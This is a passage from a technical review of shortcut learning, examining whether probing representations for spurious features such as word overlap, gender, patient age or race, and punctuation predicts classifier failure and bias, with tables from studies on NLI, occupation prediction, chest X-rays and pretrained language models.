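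These results contradict the simple hypothesis that more encoding means more failure. They give weaker support to the opposite claim, that more encoding means more robustness. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated compression with the gain in robustness across the debiased models only, for three shortcuts and three datasets:

| Shortcut | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full word overlap | 0.75 | 0.36 | |
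| Hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise | 0.67 | 0.63 | |
| Negation words | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |

SNLI is an older inference dataset, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset. Each correlation is calculated from only six to eight models. None of the seven correlations differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation above 0.71 with eight models or 0.81 with six.

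There are also exceptions. On SNLI, two debiased models encoded overlap less than the ordinary model (4.2 and 4.1 against 4.6) but did better on the conflicting pairs (62.0% and 55.7% against 48.4%). With negation words on MNLI, confidence regularisation raised compression from 2.42 to 2.85 but did not change accuracy on hard examples. Mendelson and Belinkov say their work shows that unbiased predictions imply biased representations, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

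### Necessary and irrelevant features

The rise in encoding may occur because a good model needs to represent word overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary for it but not sufficient. For example, two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis are irrelevant, but the word "not" is often necessary. If the premise is "The train arrived early", the hypothesis "The train did not arrive" is a contradiction, and removing "not" turns it into an entailment. However, "not" is insufficient to determine the label, because the same premise entails "The train did not arrive late".

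Let *X* be the feature, *z* the rest of the input and *Y* the label. Write *Y(X = x)* for the label that the input would have if somebody set the feature to *x*. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, for an input that has both the feature and the label:

*PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, z, Y = y )*

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, for an input that has neither:

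*PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, z, Y ≠ y )*

A feature's overall PN is the average over the contexts *z* in which the feature occurs with the label, and PS has a corresponding average. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so "not" and the exclamation marks are both spurious, but only "not" has a high PN.

To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the feature with other words that fit the context, then relabelled the results by hand. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. These are rough because the sample had only 20 examples, but punctuation clearly differs from the other two features.

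A classifier that handles a necessary feature correctly has to combine it with other features. For example, it might represent "full overlap, but with subject and object exchanged", and a probe could recover the overlap from that combination. An irrelevant feature isn't needed in such combinations, so preserving it does little to reduce the training loss once it stops predicting the label.

In 2022, Joshi and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two integers were identical, and the presence of a 2 was an irrelevant spurious feature. In another, a 2 reversed that label, so networks needed to detect it to predict the label correctly. They trained small recurrent networks on data with different correlations between the 2 and the label. As the correlation weakened, the irrelevant 2 became harder to extract, but the necessary 2 remained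 easy to extract even when it was statistically independent of the label.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MNLI. For the irrelevant feature, they edited the hypotheses so that 25% of the examples ended in "!!" and 90% of those had the label "neutral". The table gives the compression of each feature under five training methods. Subsampling discards examples until the feature and label are independent.

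| Training method | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The explanation predicts that these methods make shortcuts harder to extract. No method did so for negation or overlap, but subsampling and group DRO did for punctuation. After subsampling, a probe still identified punctuation with 97.7% accuracy, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

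Punctuation did not behave as predicted under the other two methods. Product of experts reduced its compression only slightly, and debiased focal loss raised it a little. Mendelson and Belinkov used methods of this kind and never tried subsampling or group DRO. Necessity therefore can't fully explain their result, since methods based on a weak model apparently leave even a useless feature in place. However, punctuation was already near the ceiling of 50 and could hardly become more extractable, so its figures can't show whether these methods would also strengthen an irrelevant feature.

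The distinction also affects what counts as a failure, because for a necessary feature, a gap in accuracy between groups may reflect the difficulty of the examples even if the classifier has learned no shortcut. Joshi and colleagues trained models only on high-overlap pairs with equally common labels, so that overlap carried no information about the label. The models still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, particularly entailed ones, which often require world knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. In the equivalent experiment with punctuation, accuracy was similar with and without the exclamation marks.

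### Gender in language models

Gender is irrelevant to occupation by Joshi and colleagues' definition, since changing "he" to "she" in a surgeon's biography doesn't change the person's occupation. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) found evidence that models that encode more gender information are more biased, although the relationship depends on the task and the head.

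They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using four versions of the training data. One was the original, biased data. Two balanced men and women within each occupation, either by repeating examples (oversampling) or by discarding them (subsampling). The fourth removed first names and gendered words (scrubbing). They also retrained each model's head on the original data. In the table, bias is the correlation across occupations between the gender gap in correct predictions and the share of women. A value of 0 would mean that the gaps did not follow the stereotype.

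| Training data | Gender compression | Bias, original head | Bias, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With the original heads, the amount of gender information a model encoded was a poor predictor of its bias. The subsampled model encoded almost as much as the ordinary one but had less than half the bias, while the scrubbed model encoded the least and remained strongly biased. With the new heads, the subsampled model's bias returned. Orgad and colleagues call its earlier improvement superficial debiasing, and they propose treating high compression as a warning that bias could return if the representation is reused.

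In another experiment, they left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a head on subsampled data. The bias was 0.15, lower than for any of the fine-tuned models, although the pretrained model's gender compression was 10.12, higher than in any of them.

The new heads also made compression a better predictor of several bias measures. For the total gap in correct predictions across occupations, the share of variation between models that compression explained rose from 5% with the original heads to 45% with the new ones. But for the total gap in false positives, that share fell from 35% to 5%.

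The relationship was much stronger in coreference resolution, where the model must decide, for example, whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary. Bias was measured as the difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, between sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that reverse them. Adding copies of the training examples with the genders swapped lowered gender compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the F1 difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points. With names removed, compression was 2.07 and the difference was 7.3 points. Overall, compression explained 82% of the variation in the F1 difference.

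That percentage overstates the independent evidence. The points are training runs with different random seeds, but they come from only four versions of the training data. Compression was about 1.5 for the two versions with exchanged genders and about 2.0 for the two without, so the result is close to a comparison of two clusters. It shows that this intervention reduced both encoding and bias, but not whether encoding would predict bias among models trained in the same way.

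*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, by Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), extended the comparison to more models and to debiasing before fine-tuning. In BERT-large, swapping genders throughout pretraining lowered gender compression in the final layer from 23.1 to 12.0, while swapping them only after pretraining lowered it to 20.3. But the two versions scored nearly the same on two of three tests of stereotyping (70.6 and 69.1 on one, 84.3 and 84.6 on the other, where 100 is ideal). In BERT-base, additional training with dropout, which switches off random units, slightly improved all three scores but raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6.

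Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that fine-tuning on the biographies greatly reduced the encoding of gender. They infer from the probe results that much of the remaining bias may lie in the head, which agrees with the head experiments by Orgad and colleagues. In contrast, the compression of word overlap rose from 1.9 to 3.2 when Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way. Overlap was necessary for their task, but gender isn't necessary for predicting an occupation. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast supports the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features.

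### Age, race and sex in medical images

The best evidence that encoding a shortcut is associated with harm comes from medical imaging. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; journal version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They probed each classifier's representation for the patient's age group, race and sex, and measured decodability by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member.

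They measured harm as a fairness gap, which is the difference in an error rate between two groups of patients. The error is calling a sick person healthy when the label is "no finding", and missing the disease when the label is a disease. The gaps between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30 percentage points.

Across models trained with different settings, those whose representations allowed a demographic attribute to be decoded more accurately had larger fairness gaps. The correlation between decodability and the fairness gap was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding", 0.81 for age with an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), and 0.59 for sex with a collapsed lung. These correlations are stronger and statistically clearer than those in the language inference experiments, and they support the opposite conclusion.

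Yang and colleagues also found that models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at other hospitals. Fairness on the original data did not reliably predict fairness at those hospitals. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, and it was negative in 5 of 16 cases.

These correlations do not show that the classifiers used the demographic information. A training setting could affect both how strongly a model encodes age and how accurately it diagnoses older patients. A fairness gap can also arise without any shortcut, for example because a disease looks different in one group or is mislabeled more often in that group.

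Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that a probe alone can't resolve this. They fitted race probes to several networks. On a disease classifier, the AUC was 0.78 for White patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients. On a network trained only on everyday photographs, it was 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. That network's training included no X-rays, so it can't have learned race as a shortcut for disease. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75.

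Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a classifier uses an attribute. They also looked for other signs of use. When they trained a network to predict race and sex as well as disease, the AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than with a probe on the ordinary classifier, while the AUC for two diagnostic labels changed by at most about 0.01. In the network's representation, the main variation associated with race and the variation associated with disease lay in different principal components. This separation is only suggestive, because principal component analysis always produces perpendicular components.

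Glocker and colleagues also corrected the test data for differences in race, age and disease rates. On one dataset, this removed the excess of Black patients whom the classifier wrongly labelled "no finding". The classifier was still worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that race caused this, but caution that their methods could miss a weak effect.

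In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) deliberately varied how strongly a network encoded a patient's age. They trained the network to detect pleural effusion and added a second head that predicted age. They could scale the gradient from the age head to make the shared representation encode age more strongly, or reverse it to make the encoding weaker. They trained networks with 25 scalings and five seeds for each, giving 125 networks per dataset.

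To measure unfairness, they calculated how steeply the rates of true and false positives changed with age. They ran the experiment on three versions of the training data:

| Training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original (patients with effusion 3 years older on average) | 0.22 |
| Biased (11 years older) | 0.67 |
| Balanced (similar ages) | −0.12, not significant |

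The paper measures encoding by the error in predicting age, so its signs are the reverse of those here. Stronger encoding of age was associated with more unfairness only when age also predicted the label in the training data, and the relationship was strongest in the biased data.

Networks that encode age to a similar degree can have very different disparities. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which a linear predictor could estimate age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

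Brown and colleagues found the same pattern for race and an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47. They did not find it for a skin classifier that detected acne less reliably in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on unfairness. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.22 (p = 0.016) for the original effusion data. These estimates are too close to justify saying that one classifier used a shortcut and the other did not.

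The intervention isn't perfectly selective either. On the original effusion data, networks that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer but less accurate overall, so part of the change in fairness could come from damage to the disease signal.

In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that a larger, general chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five public datasets. These disparities were wider than those among radiologists. The model also encoded race and other demographic information better than radiologists could recognise it. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, the encoding and the disparities occur together, but the results do not establish that one causes the other.

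### Why the comparisons disagree

The linear model from the previous section can produce either result. In that model, a probe measures only the shortcut's strength *b*, while the harm also depends on the head's angle *t* and the core strength *a*. With *a* = 2 and the head at 45 degrees, raising *b* from 1 to 2 raises the probe's accuracy from 84% to 98% and lowers accuracy on conflicting examples from 76% to 50%. If the training change that raises *b* also turns the head to 10 degrees, the probe's accuracy still rises to 98%, but accuracy on conflicting examples rises from 76% to 95%.

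Brown and colleagues came closest to changing only the encoding. Within each of their datasets, the correlation between age and disease was constant, so age was similarly useful to the heads for predicting disease. Encoding then predicted unfairness on the biased data. Between datasets, the usefulness of age changed, and encoding no longer predicted unfairness. The models that Yang and colleagues compared also learned from the same hospital's patients, which may help explain the strong correlations they found.

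Mendelson and Belinkov compared models trained with methods designed to change how the classifier uses overlap. The debiased classifiers could therefore encode more overlap but rely on it less, or combine it better with other features. Mendelson and Belinkov did not fit new heads under the same conditions or measure reliance by changing overlap alone, so their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

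Orgad and colleagues trained new heads on the same biased biographies, so differences in the original heads' training no longer obscured differences between representations. This is probably why compression became a better predictor of most of their occupation measures. But the resulting bias describes what could happen if somebody retrained the head on biased data. For the subsampled classifier, that bias was 0.70, compared with 0.32 with its original head.

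Even when the heads learn from the same data, the comparison is limited because weaker encoding means different things for different features. Weaker encoding of punctuation or gender can indicate a lower risk of failure, because the correct label does not depend on either. With negation, it may mean that the classifier has lost information it needs. Age can be both a shortcut and a real risk factor for disease, so a model that encodes less of it may be fairer but less accurate at diagnosis.

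## Does decodability before training predict which feature a classifier will use?

A probe on a finished classifier measures how strongly the representation encodes a shortcut, but not how the head learned to use it. A researcher can instead probe the network before training it on the task, to measure the signals that training will build a head from. In experiments on small networks, image classifiers and pretrained language models, training mostly selected the feature that was easier to extract at the start. Predicting which feature a classifier will use therefore requires measuring the core feature as well as the shortcut.

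### Why the easier feature has an advantage

The linear model from earlier shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose that the representation is *h = y·a·u + s·b·v + noise*, as before, and that a head starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The first step moves the weights along the average of *y·h* over the training data, which is

*a·u + c·b·v*

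Here *c* is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label minus the share in which it conflicts. In Waterbirds *c* is 0.9. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the first step of gradient descent points about 53 degrees away from the core direction *u*, and a head pointing in that direction classifies only 11% of conflicting examples correctly. The head with the best average accuracy is about 13 degrees from *u*, so gradient descent starts out relying on the shortcut much more than that head does.

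Once the network has a good fit on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, the conflicting examples turn the classifier head back towards *u*, unless the network memorises them. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, there are no conflicting examples to correct the head.

All three quantities in the formula exist before training, and the head's angle follows from them fairly closely unless a debiasing method changes it.

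### Networks with random weights

Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compared features in image networks before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. A linear probe could decode all three features from the upper layers of an untrained network with accuracy well above chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

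They then trained networks on images in which two of the features determined the label equally well. When the two were colour and shape, the trained network encoded colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. When they were shape and texture, it encoded shape better. In both cases, the better-encoded feature was the one that had been more decodable before training. Some layers of AlexNet even encoded the other feature less well than they had before training, although it predicted every label. Two pairs of features are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and this experiment measured what the networks represented, not what their outputs depended on.

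A second experiment from 2020 measured which of two features a five-layer network relied on more. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the last 16 contained a hard one, which required an exclusive-or computation. The easy feature was more decodable before training. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples. Even when the easy feature matched it in only 80%, the network relied more on the easy feature.

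Probing these networks after training was less informative. The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it had no relation to the label, but the hard feature was reliably decodable only in networks that used it.

### A proof for exclusive-or data

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a classifier can rely almost entirely on a linear shortcut rather than the features that determine the label. Each input has *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −*x*₁*x*₂, so it is +1 when the first two coordinates differ. Neither of these coordinates predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − *λ* of examples and its opposite in the rest. The other coordinates are noise.

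The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes max(0, *w·x*) and multiplies the result by an output weight, and the network averages these products. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

At first, a neuron's weight on the shortcut and its output weight each make the other grow faster, so the shortcut weight grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies the agreeing examples by a wide margin. These examples then contribute little to the gradient, so learning slows while the part of the weights that would compute the exclusive-or is still small.

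The theorem describes what happens as *d* grows. With high probability, after about log(*d*)/*η* steps at learning rate *η*, accuracy is at least 1 − *d*^(−C) on agreeing examples and at most *d*^(−C) on conflicting ones, for some positive constant *C*. The network therefore gets nearly every conflicting example wrong. Without the shortcut, it would have learned the exclusive-or with a similar amount of training.

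The theorem restricts the learning rate, the width of the network and the size of the initial weights, and it requires large batches. More importantly, *λ* must shrink faster than 1/log(*d*), so the share of conflicting examples goes to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. The theorem also describes the network after a particular number of steps, so it doesn't show what much longer training would do.

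### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easier to learn even when a probe recovers both features equally well. In their 2023 work, Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. They built inputs from a shortcut value *z_s* and a core value *z_c*:

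*x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c*

*w_s* and *w_c* are random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, and the numbers *α_s* and *α_c* amplify the two features. Besides amplification, the other form of availability is nesting, in which a feature passes through random nonlinear layers before it enters the input.

These inputs contain no added noise, so a linear function can recover both values exactly at any amplification. A probe fitted to convergence would score 100% on each feature, so its accuracy could not predict which one a network would use. Measuring how quickly or easily the probe learns each feature could still distinguish them.

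Hermann and colleagues scored a classifier's reliance from −1, if its decisions followed only the core feature, to +1, if they followed only the shortcut. They then subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier to measure bias. When both features indicated the right label 90% of the time, nonlinear networks relied on the amplified feature more than the optimal classifier did. With enough amplification, they were biased toward the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. For example, the bias was clear when the shortcut indicated the right label 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplification.

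Linear networks had little of this bias. A linear classifier can compensate for a weak signal with a large weight, so enough training can undo its early bias towards the shortcut. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and more layers increased it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying approximations, that very wide two-layer networks have the bias with ReLU units, which output max(0, *x*), but not with linear units.

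They found a similar effect in images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one of the two features. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor of the label. This may partly explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the image than the object does.

### Pretrained language models

Pretraining changes which features are easy to extract, so extractability in a language model should be measured after pretraining and before fine-tuning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) predicted reliance on a shortcut from its extractability relative to the core feature at that stage and from the share of training examples in which the shortcut occurs without the core feature (conflicting examples).

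They measured extractability by description length, the total number of bits in the online code from the previous section. A shorter description length means the feature is easier to extract. Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the core feature's, so a value above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. Their probes retrained the whole network instead of fitting a linear layer to frozen representations. The measure is therefore closer to how readily the network learns a feature than to ordinary decodability.

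The first experiments trained small recurrent networks on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is about equally easy to detect, replacing 0.1% of the training data with conflicting examples was enough to make the network ignore the shortcut. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even after a large part of the data conflicted with the shortcut. The description lengths of these two core features were about 290 and 398,000 bits. The second is longer than the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels uncompressed, because probes trained on the early blocks of labels overfitted.

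The main experiment used 20 sets of generated English sentences, which the models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one set, the core feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb was singular. "The friends of the lawyer sings" is a conflicting example because it has the shortcut but is ungrammatical. For each set, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of conflicting examples at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect (F1 above 0.99).

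The table gives the rank correlations between this share and the description lengths, across the 20 sets.

| Model | Shortcut only | Core feature only | Ratio of shortcut to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.71 | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.27 | 0.48 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.49 | 0.36 | −0.58 |

The negative correlations in the last column mean that models needed fewer conflicting examples when the core feature was relatively easy. For some pairs, models ignored the shortcut even though it agreed with the label in every training example. Measuring the core feature improved the forecast greatly for T5 but hardly at all for RoBERTa.

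These are correlations across tasks, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. A task with an obscure core feature may differ from the others in ways besides extractability. They suggest changing a feature's extractability with an intermediate round of training before fine-tuning, which would be a better test.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar relationship when they trained with a reward instead of labels (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*). They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews with positive text if the prompt contained a core feature and with negative text otherwise. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

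When the training prompts contained no conflicts, the models earned more reward on prompts with only one of the two features if the core feature was relatively extractable. The models also needed more conflicting prompts when the core feature was harder. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, conflicting prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the models did well on prompts that contained only the shortcut.

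On prompts that contained only the core feature, more evidence against the shortcut clearly improved the reward in the rating task but not in most of the others, so a model can stop following the shortcut without learning the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature. They consider this normal practice, but it means their results cover only the runs in which fine-tuning worked.

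### Competitions between 37 text features

In 2026, researchers made a much larger comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They defined 37 binary features of a passage, such as its language, whether it contains code, whether it is in capital letters and whether it makes false claims. They then trained classifiers on pairs of features that agreed perfectly. A classifier might learn to separate Spanish code from English prose, for example. Spanish prose and English code then revealed which feature it followed. (It followed the language.)

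There were 663 usable pairs of features, and each pair could be correlated in either direction. For each pair, the researchers averaged the log-odds that the classifier gave to one feature over the other on the two kinds of conflicting passage. They could assign each feature a single strength, similar to a chess player's Elo rating, so that the difference between two features' strengths approximated this average. For the fine-tuned model, strengths fitted without a given pair correctly predicted, 92.4% of the time, which of its features the classifier favored.

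Those strengths come from fine-tuning on other pairs, so they don't show what one could predict from the base model alone. To find that out, the researchers fitted linear probes to the base model's activations on the same confounded passages. Each probe shows which feature a linear head would follow if fine-tuning left the representation unchanged.

The linear model explains why one number per feature works well for these probes. The averages of the two classes differ along *a·u + b·v*, and a simple probe points in that direction. A conflicting passage lies at *a·u − b·v*, apart from noise, so its score is

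*(a·u + b·v)·(a·u − b·v) = a² − b²*

The probe predicts according to whichever feature moves the activations further. The terms containing *u·v* cancel, so this holds even if the two directions overlap.

The probes predicted the fine-tuned model better from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, than from activations averaged over the passage. With passage averages, the rank correlation between probe strengths and fine-tuned strengths was 0.63 across the 37 features, and the correlation across individual pairs was 0.52. At the last token, the distance that a feature moved the activations had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its fine-tuned strength. In three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probe results at the last token correlated with the small model's fine-tuned ranking at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for passage averages.

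Much of the disagreement involved planted marks, such as a random string inserted once. Such a mark barely changes an average over the passage, but fine-tuned classifiers often used it anyway, possibly because the model's attention can pick it out.

Decodability before training cannot predict some of the choices classifiers make between features. When the prompt named the intended feature, the fine-tuned model usually shifted towards using it, although the passage's activations hardly changed. In a few pairs of features, the one the model used also depended on the direction of the correlation. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. No single strength per feature can predict both results. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of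 fine-tuning runs produced models that used neither feature and gave nearly every passage the same label.

The researchers also added passages that broke the correlation, and found that the number of these passages mattered more than their share of the data. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the number and the share rose together, so the shares they found were required may not apply to larger training sets.

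This work has been checked less thoroughly than the rest of the evidence. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

### Benign and harmful shortcuts

If training selects the easier feature, a shortcut that is harder than the core feature should do little damage. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) call such a shortcut benign and an easier one harmful. Formally, a shortcut is harmful to a model if breaking its correlation with the label in the training data would make the label harder for that model to predict.

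The same shortcut can harm one network but not another. Suppose a white patch appears in the left corner of images of even digits and in the right corner of images of odd ones. A network that processes parts of the image separately and discards their positions can't use the patch, while an ordinary fully connected network can.

Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs to classify an input. At every layer, they assigned the input the most common label among the 29 training examples with the nearest representations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes. A low average depth means a dataset is easy for the network.

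The experiment to test this idea used pairs of images stacked vertically. The lower image was the core feature, and the upper one was a shortcut that always agreed with the label. A ResNet-18 was trained on these pairs, then tested with the upper image blanked out. The table gives its accuracy averaged over four runs, with the mean prediction depth of each feature in brackets.

| Shortcut | Core feature | Accuracy without the shortcut |
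|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

In the first five rows, the classifier clearly relied more on the easier feature. In the last row, the depths are close, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, apparently because different random starting weights led the classifier to use different features.

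"Benign" may be too strong a word for the harder shortcuts, because blanking out a shortcut is a milder test than reversing it. Suppose that in the linear model the core feature has strength 3, the shortcut has strength 2, and the two always agree in training. The best head then points along 3*u* + 2*v*. It scores 99.4% when the shortcut is absent and 91.7% when the shortcut conflicts with the label. A head that ignores the shortcut scores 99.9% in both cases.

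Prediction depth also differs from the other measures in requiring a network with at least some training, but it can still give an early warning. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where chest drains are a known shortcut. After one pass through the data, an unusual number of images already had very low prediction depths, and heat maps indicated that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The finished network had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

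Low depth is suspicious in this case because even radiologists find collapsed lungs hard to recognise. Low depth alone doesn't identify a shortcut, since an easy core feature has low depth too.

### The need to measure the core feature

A forecast based on the shortcut alone can be badly wrong. In the linear model, if a shortcut of strength 3 always agrees with the label during training, accuracy on examples where the two conflict is 8.3% when the core feature has strength 2, 50% at strength 3 and over 99.99% at strength 6.

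Similarly, Glocker and colleagues decoded race information with a network trained on everyday photographs. This predicts a shortcut only if we also know how easily the disease can be decoded from the same network and how strongly race correlates with the diagnosis in the training data.

Measuring the core feature separately also requires data in which it and the shortcut do not always occur together. Lovering and colleagues estimated the core feature's description length in English sentences by training a classifier to distinguish examples with both features from conflicting examples, which have only the shortcut. Auditors usually lack conflicting examples, and an auditor who had enough of them could also test the finished classifier directly. The forecast is more useful before training, for choosing between pretrained networks or estimating how many conflicting examples to add to the training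 data.

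## Does alignment between the shortcut and the task predict failure?

A probe's accuracy reflects a shortcut's strength but not its alignment with the head, so measuring alignment might better distinguish harmful shortcuts from harmless ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper, tested this on two small language models and concluded that alignment is a reliable signal of harm. Its results support a weaker claim, mainly because the tests for the different shortcuts are not comparable.

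### Singh's experiment

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B as binary classifiers. Singh planted two of the shortcuts in SST-2, a dataset of sentences and phrases from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For the capitalisation shortcut, negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. For the speaker-prefix shortcut, positive examples began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

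The remaining shortcut, word overlap, occurs naturally in MNLI. Singh reduced the MNLI labels to entailment and non-entailment, then split the sentence pairs into high-overlap and low-overlap groups at the median share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The shortcut matches the label when a high-overlap pair is an entailment or a low-overlap pair is not.

The shortcut ratio is the share of training examples that follow the shortcut. Singh left the remaining examples unaltered in SST-2, but in MNLI they were pairs whose overlap pointed to the wrong label. The robustness gap here is the difference in performance between a test set where every example follows the shortcut and a "clean" test set. The clean set was unaltered text for SST-2 and a balanced set of pairs for MNLI.

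To measure alignment, Singh averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of an input and fitted two logistic-regression probes, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. If their weight vectors are *w_c* and *w_s*, the measure is the absolute value of their cosine:

*CDRE = |w_c·w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)*

CDRE stands for Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement. It is 0 when the probes are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Singh computed it ten times during fine-tuning, using a probe set of 100 examples for SST-2 and 500 for MNLI.

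Higher shortcut ratios produced larger gaps. With the capitalisation shortcut, Llama's accuracy on the clean test fell from 93.2% at a ratio of 0% to 49.0% at 99%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Most of Llama's loss came between ratios of 95% and 99%, since its gap was 17.8 points at 95%.

The table gives the gaps at 99% and the approximate range of CDRE in the deep layers during training, taken from the axes of Singh's plots.

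| Shortcut | Model | Robustness gap | CDRE during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 51 points | 0.26–0.28 |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 39 points | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 points | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 points | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 points | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 11 points | 0.06–0.11 |

Singh treats the speaker prefix as a negative control. Probes recovered the prefix perfectly or almost perfectly, but its CDRE was much lower than that of capitalisation. Gemma's clean accuracy was still 84.2% at a ratio of 99%. Singh concludes that a decodable shortcut does harm only if it becomes aligned with the task direction.

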